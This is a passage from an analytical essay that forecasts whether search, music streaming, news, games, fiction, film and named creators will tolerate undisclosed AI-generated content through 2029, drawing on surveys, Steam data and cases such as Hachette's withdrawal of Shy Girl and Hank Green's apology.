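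A shop can safely use a language model to describe the 500 kettles it stocks if the descriptions are accurate and help people choose. It would break Google's rules if it published 5,000 pages with titles such as "best kettle in Leeds" and "best kettle in Hull" that differ only in the name of the town. Google also lists, as an example of abuse, running several websites to hide the scale of such an operation. It ranks offending sites lower or removes them from its results.

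Google enforces this rule through periodic updates. Its *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) reports that people saw 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content in search results after the changes of spring 2024. Google measured this itself, and it had promised 40%. It released another spam update in August 2026. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes that update as apparently aimed at AI text that websites had mass-produced to attract search traffic. *The August 2026 Google Spam Update* (Gabe, 2026) includes AI-generated pages among its case studies, along with thin affiliate sites, which exist mainly to earn commission by sending shoppers elsewhere.

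Low-value pages can hurt a site even after they are gone. Southern (2026), in *Google Says Old Low-Value Pages May Affect Site Recovery*, reports a warning from Google's John Mueller that its systems may keep judging a site by its old low-value pages, and that the site needs time to prove its worth again. This works like an exposure penalty, except that it applies because the pages are useless, whether or not readers discover anything. Labelling all 5,000 kettle pages as AI-written therefore wouldn't protect the shop.

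In *Prediction*, Ray (2026) expects Google's next big update to target fake authors as well as mass-produced AI text. Unlike an unsigned product description, an invented expert with a generated portrait gives readers a false reason to trust the page, much as Milli Vanilli's false vocal credits misled listeners.

AI articles already do badly in search. eWeek reports Graphite's finding that people wrote 86% of the top-ranking pages in Google Search, although AI was writing about half of new articles. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) suggests this may be why AI's share stopped growing. However, the figures don't prove that Google ranks pages lower because AI wrote them. Google has long favoured pages that many other sites link to, and Visokay and colleagues found the least AI text on such sites.

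Readers object to the general effect of all this text. In a survey of American adults by Dolezal and colleagues, 83% thought AI was replacing individual writing styles with a uniform voice, and 61% thought it was narrowing the range of ideas online. The researchers then tested these beliefs on websites sampled over 33 months. AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, so readers seem to be right about ideas. They found no significant evidence that styles had converged or that pages had become less accurate, although most people believed both. With only 33 monthly samples, they could have missed a modest change.

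There is about a 90% chance that the markets for ordinary product copy and small-business web pages will still tolerate undisclosed AI production at the end of 2029. This forecast would be wrong if Google began to rank accurate, useful pages lower simply because AI wrote them, or required an AI label for pages to rank well. Google will probably keep removing pages mass-produced for search engines, whether people or AI write them.

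### Music nobody is listening to closely

Streaming services carried music by invented artists long before AI could write a song. In 2016 the trade publication Music Business Worldwide reported that Spotify was filling mood playlists with tracks by musicians who didn't seem to exist outside the service. Spotify denied creating fake artists. The names were often pseudonyms for real composers, whom production companies paid for the music.

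A streaming service might want such tracks because they can cost it less in royalties. "The Ghosts in the Machine", a later article by the journalist Liz Pelly for Harper's Magazine, described an internal Spotify programme called Perfect Fit Content that promoted this cheaper music. By 2023 the programme supplied nearly all the tracks on more than 150 playlists, including Deep Focus and Cocktail Jazz. In 2024 the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter identified Johan Röhr as the composer behind more than 650 artist names, whose music had drawn about 15 billion streams.

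Musicians were angry because each commissioned track took a place that might have gone to one of theirs. Listeners did very little, and Spotify kept gaining subscribers. Someone who plays Deep Focus while writing a report may never look at the artist's name. Leaving would also mean giving up every other song on the service, so some who did mind may have put up with it.

AI makes this kind of music even cheaper, and anyone can upload it. Deezer has published the clearest figures. *Dream machine* (2026) cites a rise in fully AI-generated tracks from 34% of Deezer's new uploads in November 2025 to 44%, or 75,000 a day, by April 2026. In July, RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) put the daily count at 90,000. Europa Press' *La música generada con IA supera ya el 50%* (2026) reported that AI tracks made up more than half of daily uploads, though PCW Plus' *A Deezer törölni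 kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* says this was the case on the busiest days in June.

PCW Plus reports that AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 may have been fraudulent. If the fraud rate is still 85%, real people listening to AI tracks account for 0.15% to 0.45% of all Deezer streams.

The fraud works because streaming services divide a pool of money according to streams. Someone uploads thousands of AI tracks and has software play each one a modest number of times, so that no single track looks suspicious. Suppose a service has €10 million to share out in a month, AI tracks get 2% of streams, and 85% of those streams are fake. If the service didn't detect the fraud, it would pay the fraudsters €170,000 that would otherwise go to other musicians. Deezer excludes the streams it identifies as fake from its royalty calculation.

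In July 2026 Deezer went further and started deleting fully AI-generated tracks that had been used for fraud or not played for at least six months. By October it had kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations, according to Wendel (2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Deezer also promised to add a switch before the end of 2026 that lets listeners exclude AI music from their searches.

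In November 2026 Deezer and the polling company Ipsos published a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries. It found that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's own data indicate that 57% of people do have some. If the two figures described the same people, at least 31% would have AI music in their playlists without realising it. The survey also found that 72% of streaming users want to know when a service recommends AI music, and 80% of people want it labelled.

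This looks more like ignorance than indifference, although people who ask for labels in a survey may not change what they play. Labels did little harm to electronic dance music in the experiments, and background jazz may be closer to it than to pop. Deezer's new switch will be a better test than the survey. Turning it on takes almost no effort, so if only a few percent of listeners do, most can't mind very much.

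Some services lack Deezer's reasons to look for AI music. A service that commissions or licenses cheap tracks for its own playlists would save money by using AI, and if it labelled everyone else's AI tracks, it would have to label its own. Undisclosed AI use in music may therefore last longest in the tracks that services source for their own playlists.

There is about a 60% chance that at the end of 2029 most streaming listeners will still hear AI-made background tracks without a visible label. The forecast would be wrong if Spotify, the largest service, automatically detected and tagged fully AI-generated tracks by then, as Deezer does.

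### From a data feed to a story

Software was writing news for years before ChatGPT. It works best on subjects such as company earnings, sports results and the weather, where every story follows the same pattern and the facts come as numbers.

Suppose a toolmaker reports its quarterly results. A data company sends a record with the firm's name, its revenue of $210 million, up from $200 million a year earlier, and its earnings of 55 cents a share, compared with the 50 cents analysts had predicted. The program checks that no field is empty and no value is absurd. It then calculates, as a reporter would, that revenue rose by 5% and earnings beat the forecast by 10%.

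Rules turn those results into words. One rule might use "beat" if earnings are more than 2% above the forecast, "fell short of" if they are more than 2% below it, and "matched" in between. Another sets the order of the facts, so that a loss comes before a small rise in revenue. The program then fills in a template and prints "The company earned 55 cents a share, which beat analysts' forecast of 50 cents. Revenue rose 5% to $210 million." It chooses from a set of alternative phrases so that a hundred such stories don't sound identical.

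A program writes a football report the same way, using a list of goals and times. If the winning goal came after the 80th minute, the program labels it a late winner. For a weather report, it turns a 70% chance of rain into "rain is likely".

The Associated Press began automating its earnings stories in 2014, using software from Automated Insights and data from Zacks Investment Research. Its reporters had been writing about 300 such stories a quarter, and it expected the software to produce up to 4,400. Most of the new stories covered small companies that no reporter had been writing about. Each story ended with a note that software had generated it.

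In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu found that these automated stories increased trading in the companies' shares. The companies had already announced their results, so the stories contained no new information, but they brought the results to more people. The line disclosing the software evidently didn't stop readers from acting on the stories.

Templated reports can still contain errors when the data or the rules are wrong. In July 2015 an automated story reported that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year, when their value had more than doubled. Netflix had just split each share into seven, and the software hadn't allowed for this. A share that doubles in value and then splits into seven costs two-sevenths of its old price, which is 71% less. In June 2017 the Los Angeles Times' earthquake program announced a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off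 Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925, after the US Geological Survey sent out an alert while correcting its old records. Both mistakes were easy to check, and neither publisher gave up automation because of them.

Readers forgive software authorship more readily than clumsy writing. In August 2023 the newspaper chain Gannett paused its automated reports on high school sports after people mocked them online. One report printed the template's placeholders instead of the teams' mascots, and others repeated the same odd phrases. As with bulk search pages, people objected to bad writing that nobody seemed to have read before publication.

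Language models have since made this work more flexible and a little riskier. A template can only print what is in the data, but a language model can add a plausible detail that isn't, or leave out what matters. ESPN began publishing AI-written recaps of some women's football and lacrosse matches in September 2024, with a label and a check by a human editor. An early recap didn't mention that the match was the last of Alex Morgan's career, which was the main reason many people cared about it. The match data would have included the score and the scorers, but not the fact that she was retiring.

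The summer 2025 audit of American newspapers found AI text in about 9% of articles, especially at small local papers and on subjects such as the weather. Unlike ESPN, the publishers rarely disclosed it.

Experiments suggest that authorship labels affect readers' ratings, though not very much. In 2020 Andreas Graefe and Nina Bohlken combined 12 studies, with 4,473 participants, that compared automated news with news written by people. Readers found the two equally credible, but rated the human stories slightly higher for quality and much higher for readability. They also rated a story higher when they believed a person had written it, and Graefe and Bohlken warn that this may tempt publishers not to disclose automation. Most of these studies tested templates, which produce flat prose that a language model can easily improve on, so the gap in readability has probably narrowed since.

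These ratings are weak evidence of what a publisher would lose. Few people subscribe to a newspaper for its rainfall totals, and readers who learn that software wrote them can still use them. Bylined reporting raises other problems, because readers can't check an interview against a data feed.

There is about a 90% chance that the markets for routine earnings, sports and weather reports will still tolerate undisclosed AI production at the end of 2029. The forecast would be wrong if subscribers left a large publisher because they learned that software wrote its reports, and the publisher withdrew the reports for that reason even though they were accurate.

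## Franchises, series fiction and video games

Franchises are groups of works that share a name or a cast of characters, such as Marvel films, Call of Duty games and long-running detective series. Fans care about them far more than readers care about a particular rainfall report, but there is still a good argument that franchise owners can use AI without disclosing it.

Buyers choose franchises by brand and rarely ask who made them. Most of the makers are already anonymous, and hardly any player could name the artist who painted a wall in a shooting game. Fans also want each instalment to resemble the last, which suits AI because it learns by imitation. The Stratemeyer Syndicate relied on brand names, anonymous writers and a consistent formula, and its readers forgave it.

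The argument is strong for scenery, translation and cheap series novels. It is much weaker for lead characters, because fans know them well enough to notice when something is wrong, and a famous name gives angry fans an obvious target.

### Games that disclose AI get fewer reviews

Video games offer the best data because Steam requires developers to disclose AI use. *AI in Games* (Burton, 2025), written for the data firm Game Oracle, examines how a developer's use of AI affects the number of reviews a game gets in its first month.

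PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* describes a sample of 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, 17.9% of which disclosed AI use. In the raw figures from Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales*, games that disclosed AI use averaged 4 reviews in their first month, and the others averaged 7. Among games with at least 100 reviews, players rated those that disclosed AI use slightly lower, at 84.6% compared with 88.3%.

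When Burton compared games with similar publishers, developers and genres, the gap widened, with games that disclosed AI getting about 53% fewer reviews than those that didn't. Weak games lost nothing by disclosing AI, presumably because few people would have bought them anyway. Established studios lost the most, an estimated 40% to 60% according to Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals*.

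This counts against the franchise argument. If sales depended on the brand, AI use should have been safest for well-known studios.

A larger count, *Three years of AI on Steam* by the pseudonymous analyst fragwyz, points the same way. It covers the store pages of all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. By mid-2026, about one new game in three disclosed using AI. Games that disclosed it were only about 55% as likely as other games launched in the same month to reach 100 reviews, and that ratio had not improved in two years. They made up between 10% and 27% of estimated sales from late 2025, still less than their share of releases.

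### Why analysts count reviews

Steam doesn't publish sales, so outsiders estimate them from public reviews, which tend to be more numerous for games that sell more. A common rule of thumb is 30 sales per review. By that rule, a $10 game with 100 reviews would have sold about 3,000 copies and brought in $30,000, before discounts and Steam's 30% cut. Fragwyz warns that such estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

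By this rule, the average AI game in Burton's sample sold about 120 copies in its first month, compared with about 210 for the average game without AI. So most of the games in these studies sell very few copies. Fragwyz estimates that the top 1% of games take about 94% of all revenue, and that the median game with any reviews earns about $300. A new Call of Duty belongs to that top 1%, so averages over thousands of obscure games are an unreliable guide to it.

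Review counts are also a misleading measure of sales if AI changes the share of buyers who write reviews. Some players post reviews to protest against AI, which would make an AI game's sales look higher than they were. Others may find an AI game too dull to review, which would make its sales look lower.

### Poorer games may simply use more AI

A developer who can't afford an artist is more likely to use an image generator, and is also less likely to have money for marketing. Suppose 100 well-funded games get 100 reviews each and 100 poorly funded games get 20 each, whether or not they use AI. If 10 of the well-funded developers and 40 of the poorly funded ones use AI, the AI games will average 36 reviews, 47% fewer than the average of 68 for the others, even though using AI had no effect on any game's reviews.

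Burton adjusted for publishers and experience, but couldn't observe budgets, marketing or polish. Game Oracle argues, according to PC Gamer, that a hidden factor would have to nearly triple the odds of using AI and also cut reviews by 22% to explain the result. A shortage of money could plausibly do both. The 22% figure also seems too low, because a factor that cuts a game's reviews by 22% can't by itself create a gap of 53%.

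Carless's mid-2026 survey, reported in *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?*, asked roughly 3,800 committed Steam players how they felt about buying games that disclose AI use. About 43% had no problem with it, 26% were neutral and 31% viewed it negatively. WN Hub's *Only 8% of gamers are strictly against AI-generated content in Steam games* divides the negative group into the 23.3% of respondents who were not pleased and the 8.1% who would refuse to buy.

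If only the players who refuse to buy AI games stayed away, a labeled game would lose about 8% of its buyers. If every displeased player stayed away too, it would lose 31%. Both figures are well below 53%. Some of the difference may arise because early sales help a game get noticed, so a small initial loss can grow. The respondents had also entered giveaways and may not be typical buyers. But the most likely explanation is that many AI games would have sold badly anyway.

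The experimental game market pointed to an even smaller loss, though no game there had a reputation to protect.

Fragwyz also compared what developers disclosed for 138 successful AI games and 400 that flopped. Developers mentioned AI images for 72% of the flops and 57% of the successful games. They were three times as likely to mention AI voices and AI translation for the successful games as for the flops. Games with bigger budgets have more dialogue to record and more languages to translate it into, so this difference is not good evidence that AI voices help sales.

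### What players object to

*Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) compared 166,745 reviews of AI-disclosed games with 341,447 reviews of games that use procedural generation. Procedural generation is an older technique in which software builds levels or landscapes from a designer's rules, as in the space game *No Man's Sky*. Players recommended the AI-disclosed games in 68.4% of reviews and the procedural ones in 86.3%.

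Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI games mentioned AI, and about half of those still recommended the game. Excluding the reviews that mentioned AI would raise the recommendation rate for AI games by about one percentage point, to 69.3%. Open complaints about AI therefore explain very little of the 18-point gap. The rest could exist because the AI games are worse, or because players dislike the results of AI without recognising the cause.

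The gap also varied by genre, at 27.5 points for action games, 2.3 for adventure games and 1.6 for simulations. Players were more lenient towards AI games in Early Access, which are sold before they are finished. Some reviewers assumed the AI art was a placeholder that a human artist would replace.

To find out why players object, Bazzaz and Cooper read 600 reviews that mentioned AI. They chose mostly negative ones, so the sample shows the reasons for objecting but not how common they are. Many reviewers took AI art as a sign that the developer didn't care. Once they spotted some AI work, they doubted the rest of the game, including parts that people may have made.

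Others objected on principle and gave a thumbs down to games they had enjoyed. One wrote, "If you can't pay artists you don't deserve my support." This weakens the premise that nobody cares about anonymous makers, since the reviewer knew nothing about the artists except that the developer hadn't hired them.

A few reviewers wanted more AI, and complained about bad translations that a chatbot could have fixed quickly. Others enjoyed games in which AI characters answer whatever the player types. These characters give the player something new, whereas a generated wall texture mostly saves the developer money.

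The survey answers follow the same division. When Carless asked players which uses of AI were acceptable, they most often named coding, followed by prototypes and placeholders. Even so, 56% thought developers should disclose AI coding tools, a disclosure that Steam no longer requires.

Players can also suspect AI in games that don't use it. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, searched negative reviews for words common in arguments about AI, such as "soulless", "lazy" and "stolen". They found at least one of these words in 24.3% of negative reviews of games with an AI label and in 14.4% of those of games without one. On their main measure the difference was not statistically significant, partly because they had only 19 unlabelled games. VICE's *Steam Reviews Have a Serious AI Problem That Needs to Be Fixed* reports that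 the role-playing game *Shrine's Legacy* received negative reviews from players who, its developer says, wrongly accused it of using AI.

### What hidden use would cost

None of these comparisons can show what happens to a developer who hides AI use, because the games that disclosed it faced the penalty for the label but not the penalty for being caught hiding it.

Burton assumed that developers disclose honestly, because lying to the shop that provides their income would be risky. But only 17% of the players Carless surveyed believed that developers fully disclose AI art and sound. Fragwyz gives them some reason for doubt, using archived store pages to show that 22% of AI games with significant revenue added the disclosure after release, in one case 20 months later. Many of these disclosures came around January 2026, when Steam rewrote its rule, so some developers may have been unsure what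 they had to declare. Because these games sold for months without a label, comparing their sales before and after would give the best available estimate of how late disclosure affects sales, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

Some developers admit to a little AI use and leave out the rest. Bazzaz and Cooper found players who checked disclosures against the game itself and treated understated ones as lies. When one developer claimed to have used AI only for inspiration, a reviewer pointed to hands with three fingers.

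Individual hits have survived much worse publicity. *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* shipped with some AI-made placeholder art, and in December 2025 the Indie Game Awards took back two prizes because of it. The game kept its much better-known Game of the Year title from The Game Awards. *Crimson Desert* also shipped with AI placeholders and sold millions of copies, according to PC Gamer. The developer of the shooter *Arc Raiders* called the backlash against AI in games "sensational", according to Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026), yet the game was a surprise hit.

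Call of Duty is the franchise that best fits the argument. The games site Aftermath reported that Steam's rule forced its publisher, Activision, to admit to using AI to make cosmetic items, which players buy to decorate their characters and weapons. Players had long suspected this. They complained, but Activision continued the series and kept using AI in it.

These cases suggest that a very popular game can survive the exposure of its AI use, at least when AI made only small parts of it. They are a biased sample, though, because a game that failed after a scandal attracts less attention than one that thrived. The new *Crazy Taxi* may be a less successful example. A PC Gamer writer felt that people had talked more about its developer's AI use than about anything in the game.

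### Series novels under invented names

The franchise argument works best for self-published series fiction. Romance and crime readers come back for familiar plots, and a pen name works as a brand. An earlier version of Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel's study of the book market, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), quotes a seller of AI book-writing services that recommends romance and thrillers because their readers are loyal and their structures are predictable.

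Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to more than 300,000 by late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026). Reimers and Waldfogel ran an AI detector on more than 50,000 books of all kinds and detected AI in 30% of new books in 2023, 45% in 2024 and over 60% during 2025, according to estimates quoted in Conversable Economist's *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026). These shares include books that a person mostly wrote.

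Readers gave the AI books fewer and lower ratings. Few ratings usually mean few readers, and Reimers and Waldfogel checked this measure against estimated sales. But the latest version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), attributes most of the gap in readership to differences between authors. People whose books already sold poorly were much more likely to take up AI. The researchers could test for this because they were able to follow authors over time. Comparisons of games on Steam may have the same problem.

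Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample of self-published genre novels is closer to series fiction. Books with AI text in more than a quarter of their passages accounted for almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 and about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. By the end of that period, they also made up 31% of new arrivals in their genres' top 25.

Most sold little, but the best-selling one sold 80,431 copies in a year and brought in $643,000. One author name earned $1.7 million from eight such books, before Amazon's share. Coral Hart, by contrast, produced 200 romances and sold about 50,000 copies in one year, or about 250 copies a book, according to Krass in *AI-Assisted Writing*.

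The author with eight books and $1.7 million has a following to lose, as a franchise does, unlike Hart, whose sales are spread over 21 pen names. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that a prolific AI pen name could build such a following by shortening the wait between instalments, though they have no data on this.

Subscriptions make readers more forgiving. Members of Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's lending service, pay a monthly fee, so they lose no money when they abandon a dull book. In genres with many titles on the service, the sales lead of books without AI text over AI books was 8.5 percentage points smaller.

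Other writers bear much of the cost. Even among novels with no AI text, early revenue per title was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. It rose only in the fantasy and horror genre, where AI text appeared latest. Readers who find out that a book was written by AI tend to blame the retailer. One review of a book by Bill Johns, who has put 445 books written by ChatGPT on sale, begins "Shame on Amazon".

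There is about an 80% chance that the market for self-published series fiction will still tolerate undisclosed AI production at the end of 2029. Amazon could quickly prove this forecast wrong by showing shoppers the AI declarations it already collects. If sales of the declared books then fell by a third or more, it would show that readers had tolerated AI use because they didn't know about it, not because they didn't care. Hachette's treatment of *Shy Girl* suggests that traditional publishers are less likely to tolerate it.

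### Film and television

Audiences have tolerated AI-generated scenery. *The Eternaut*, a Netflix series based on a famous Argentine comic, came out in April 2025 and includes a shot of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. That July, Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that generative AI had produced the shot about ten times faster than ordinary visual effects would have. Viewers hadn't made an issue of the shot before then, and the disclosure didn't stop Netflix from going ahead with a second season.

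Fans of Alvin and the Chipmunks were much less relaxed about a change to the characters. In 2026 a supposed new design for Alvin spread online ahead of a planned film, and fans complained that it was AI-made. The producers had to say that it wasn't the real design. In November the franchise's official YouTube channel released a children's song video, and fans alleged that it was entirely AI-generated. Valdez (2026), in *Alvin & The Chipmunks Just Made Their AI Controversy Much Worse*, reports that one fan account asked others not to watch it. Fans have offered no proof of AI use, but they had clearly been looking for mistakes.

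Fans' love of consistency may not help AI, because people who have watched a character for twenty years are unusually good at noticing when its face is slightly wrong.

Openly recreating a lead character is less likely to anger fans, but it can still anger actors. In May 2025 the game Fortnite introduced a Darth Vader who talked to players in an AI copy of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones, who had voiced Vader since 1977, died in 2024, and his family agreed to the copy. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a labour complaint, arguing that the game's owner had replaced actors' work without bargaining over the change.

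Filmmakers can also defend AI in public on grounds of cost. Jon Erwin, the director of *Young Washington*, argued that AI had kept the production safe and affordable (D'Silva, 2026, *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director*). That film had no existing fans to offend, so it is weak evidence of how a Star Wars audience would respond.

### What the unions can stop

Hollywood's unions are in a stronger position than the cinema musicians of 1930 were, because studios need actors' faces and voices as well as their work on future films. In June 2026, SAG-AFTRA members approved a contract with protections against synthetic performers, with 91.42% in favour on a turnout of 19.25% (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). The union holds that copying an actor's image or voice requires consent (Montañez Romero, 2026, *La IA divide a Hollywood*).

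Directors have also negotiated limits on AI. In *Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections* (Lindsay, 2026), Nolan, who leads the directors' guild, praises the AI language the guild had agreed with the studios. The Writers Guild's 2023 contract, which ended a strike of almost five months, required studios to tell writers when material they were given was AI-generated.

These agreements protect the people who sign them. A studio that tells a screenwriter about AI material doesn't have to tell the audience, and an actor who consents to a copy of their voice has no duty to announce it. The contracts also do little for translators and the many visual effects artists who work without a union.

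Games workers have less bargaining power, but many oppose generative AI. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) cites an industry survey in which 52% of professionals thought generative AI was harming the industry, up from 18% two years earlier. Among visual and technical artists, the figure was 64%. The paper's first author co-founded a company that sells AI tools to developers, and so had no obvious reason to exaggerate the hostility. PC Gamer reports another survey, in which 88.4% of games workers wanted Steam to make developers declare any use of generative AI. Studios therefore employ many people who know where AI was used and think the public should be told.

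### Which parts will pass unremarked

The evidence suggests the following division.

| Part of a franchise | Likely response to hidden AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | Almost none | Players can't see it, and accept it more than any other use |
| Backgrounds and props | Little, unless there are visible mistakes | Few people look closely |
| Translation | Little, if somebody checks it | Some players already ask for it |
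| Minor voices | Some complaints from players, more from actors | Robotic delivery is easy to hear, and actors lose work |
| Lead characters | Strong | Fans notice small changes, and actors own their likenesses |
| Story | Little for pen names, strong for credited writers | Readers can't easily detect it, but a credited writer claims to have written it |

Tolerance for AI voices in minor roles is the least certain. Software speech is improving quickly, so players may soon stop noticing it, and the remaining opposition would come from actors. Steam's AI label may also deter fewer players. Fragwyz projects that games disclosing AI use will pass half of all releases in 2027 or 2028, and avoiding them would then mean giving up most new games.

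There is about an 80% chance that, at the end of 2029, big franchises in games, film and television will still be able to use undisclosed AI for backgrounds, translation and other minor elements without losing much when it becomes known. This forecast would be wrong if several of them had to remove such material after exposure because sales or audiences had fallen. The chance is closer to 15% for a leading performance that a studio secretly generated with AI. That estimate would be too low if audiences learned of such a performance and the next instalment still sold as well as expected.

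## Named authors, musicians and hosts

Someone who has listened to the same podcast host every week for six years knows about the host's dog, bad knee and opinions on airports. Part of what they tune in for is an hour with that particular person. If software produced next week's episode in a perfect copy of the host's voice, the listener wouldn't notice, but they also wouldn't be spending that hour with the host, however good the episode was.

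Books and records can work the same way. Suppose a reader would pay $12 for a certain novel whoever wrote it, and another $18 because a favourite novelist wrote it. A reader who learns that AI wrote it has no reason to pay the $18, so the retained value is 12/30, or 0.4. In general,

*f* = *w* / (*w* + *r*)

where *w* is what the work would be worth from a stranger and *r* is what the buyer pays for the connection to its maker. In the payment experiments, the makers were strangers, so *r* was close to zero, and the label should have made little difference.

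A detective novel provides a rare test of this outside the laboratory. *The Cuckoo's Calling*, by the unknown Robert Galbraith, sold about 1,500 hardbacks in Britain after it came out in April 2013. That July the Sunday Times revealed that Galbraith was J. K. Rowling, and the book soon became a number one bestseller, though its text had not changed. Some of the new buyers had never heard of the book before, so the jump overstates how much Rowling's name influenced people who had.

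Music fans seem to care most when AI imitates an artist they know. A survey by the entertainment data company Luminate found especially negative attitudes to new AI songs in the style of an existing artist, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), several listeners said that an artist's personality and a song's history influenced their judgement.

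A famous author with a retained value of 0.4 has a strong reason to hide AI use. In the worked example from Wu and colleagues' model, sellers at that level do best by hiding it unless the platform adds a penalty. But a famous author also has more to lose, because exposure can hurt the sales of every later book.

### Podcast hosts

Edison Research asked weekly podcast listeners how they would feel if their favourite host started using an AI-generated version of themselves to host the show. According to Talkers' *Edison* (2026), 66% reacted negatively. A third would feel "deceived", a third "upset" and 28% "betrayed". Only 14% would be "impressed", 12% optimistic and 10% fascinated.

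"Betrayed" is a strong word for a reaction to a change in how a free audio programme is made, and it suggests that many listeners think of the host as something like a friend. But the question was hypothetical and was about each person's favourite host, where the reaction should be strongest. As Talkers reports it, the question also didn't specify whether the host would announce the change, and the survey didn't measure whether anyone would stop listening.

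Bill Simmons, who founded the Spotify-owned podcast network The Ringer, tried a milder use of AI. In spring 2026, some of the network's shows began to carry sponsored segments that used ChatGPT for research. *Bill Simmons Ends The Ringer's ChatGPT Partnership After Fan Backlash* (Katz, 2026) reports that Simmons ended the deal, saying "our audience just didn't like them". OpenAI openly sponsored the segments, so deceit can't explain the reaction. Listeners may have disliked them partly because they were adverts, and Simmons gave no audience figures.

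### The novel that Hachette withdrew

Mia Ballard self-published *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette later published a British edition and planned an American one for May 2026. Neither mentioned AI to readers. Readers became suspicious, and The New York Times presented its evidence in March. Hachette then investigated and, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*, concluded that AI had generated large portions of the book. Hachette stopped selling the British edition and cancelled the American one. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* quotes The New York Times as saying this was apparently the first novel a major publisher had pulled over evidence of AI use.

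The claim that *Shy Girl* contains AI text is fairly well supported. Dunne reports in *Major publisher Hachette pulls horror novel 'Shy Girl' over AI allegations* that a detection program rated the book 78% AI-generated, and Hachette pulled it despite having a financial reason to clear it. Who put the text there is still disputed, and Ballard blames an acquaintance who edited the manuscript.

Hachette's concern for its own reputation explains this case better than the connection between author and reader does. The British edition had sold only 1,800 copies, according to The Washington Times, and few of those buyers can have followed Ballard for long.

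Jerry Falade's thriller *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* was withdrawn from sale before the public could read it. In summer 2026 it attracted a 14-way auction and an offer of more than $2 million. His agents then withdrew it, telling publishers they could no longer authenticate the manuscript, according to People of Color in Tech's *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations* (2026). Falade denies using AI, and nobody has published proof that he did.

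Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) cites a Deadline report that the decision was mainly about money, because any question of AI use might leave the book and its film adaptations without copyright protection. A publisher may worry about this even if it expects readers not to care. A human ghostwriter can sign over the copyright, but American law gives a publisher no copyright in AI-generated text.

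Film Stories' *The book deal* quotes Falade as saying that the agency dropped him within six hours of the rumours starting. It also quotes his complaint that three Black authors had major deals cancelled or disrupted in 2026 over suspicions of AI use, while popular white writers who admit to using it are doing fine. Three cases are too few to establish bias, but publishers who act on rumour are more likely to act on prejudice than publishers who wait for evidence.

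### Four words in a Hank Green video

Hank Green has made educational videos for nearly 20 years and has about 32 million subscribers across several YouTube channels. On 22 July 2026 he posted a video about stars that included an AI-made graphic with wrong figures. He apologised, said he had been in a rush and had found the image online, and cut that part of the video.

A week later, in a video with a guest, Green said "I appreciate the pushback". Chatbots often use this phrase when a user challenges them, and viewers concluded that he was reading an AI script. Green replied on X that he had ad-libbed the line, but added that he had used ChatGPT for research. He later deleted the post and apologised in a longer one on Reddit for relying too heavily on AI for research. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m mortified’: YouTube star Hank Green apologizes for ChatGPT overuse*, reports that Green decided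 to pause his personal channel and two daily word puzzles. On 7 August Green published a policy that bars AI from writing his scripts, supplying his main ideas or serving as a source.

AI use is established only for the research and the graphic. Nobody has shown that AI wrote any of Green's words, and Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos* accepts that the line was his own. Green's case counts as AI assistance under the definitions used here, but his fans were still upset. Readers in Raj and colleagues' experiments marked down AI-assisted stories as much as stories credited entirely to AI.

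Green had also raised expectations by frequently criticizing AI and by telling Digiday that any ChatGPT-written words in a script would be "a failure of the policy". Rogelberg quotes him telling fans, "You need to know that my words are mine." He added that he had been working so fast that his own process wasn't clear to him, which makes that promise hard to keep.

The admission also changed how some fans saw older work. In 2025 Green and his channel SciShow had apologised for a video that treated knitting clumsily, and most people accepted this as a human error. After the ChatGPT dispute, several people asked whether AI had written that script too, according to Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy* (2026). Green denies it. A creator with a large back catalogue therefore risks losing trust in all of it. Wu and colleagues' model covers a single sale, so it leaves out this risk.

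*Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026) reports that many other creators took notice and began to reconsider their own AI use. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes Green's policy as one of several voluntary standards among serious YouTubers that go well beyond YouTube's requirements.

### Two acts that nobody had seen play

The Velvet Sundown appeared on Spotify in June 2025 with four named members and two albums of songs that sounded like 1970s rock. Reddit users became suspicious when the songs kept turning up in their recommended playlists. Can't Get Much Higher's *An AI Band Went Viral. So What?* quotes a post on X in the group's name that dismissed the "lazy, baseless theory" that it was AI. In July the band admitted that it was AI. Its Spotify page now describes a synthetic music project with human creative direction, according to UPM's *AI impact on the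 music industry* (2025).

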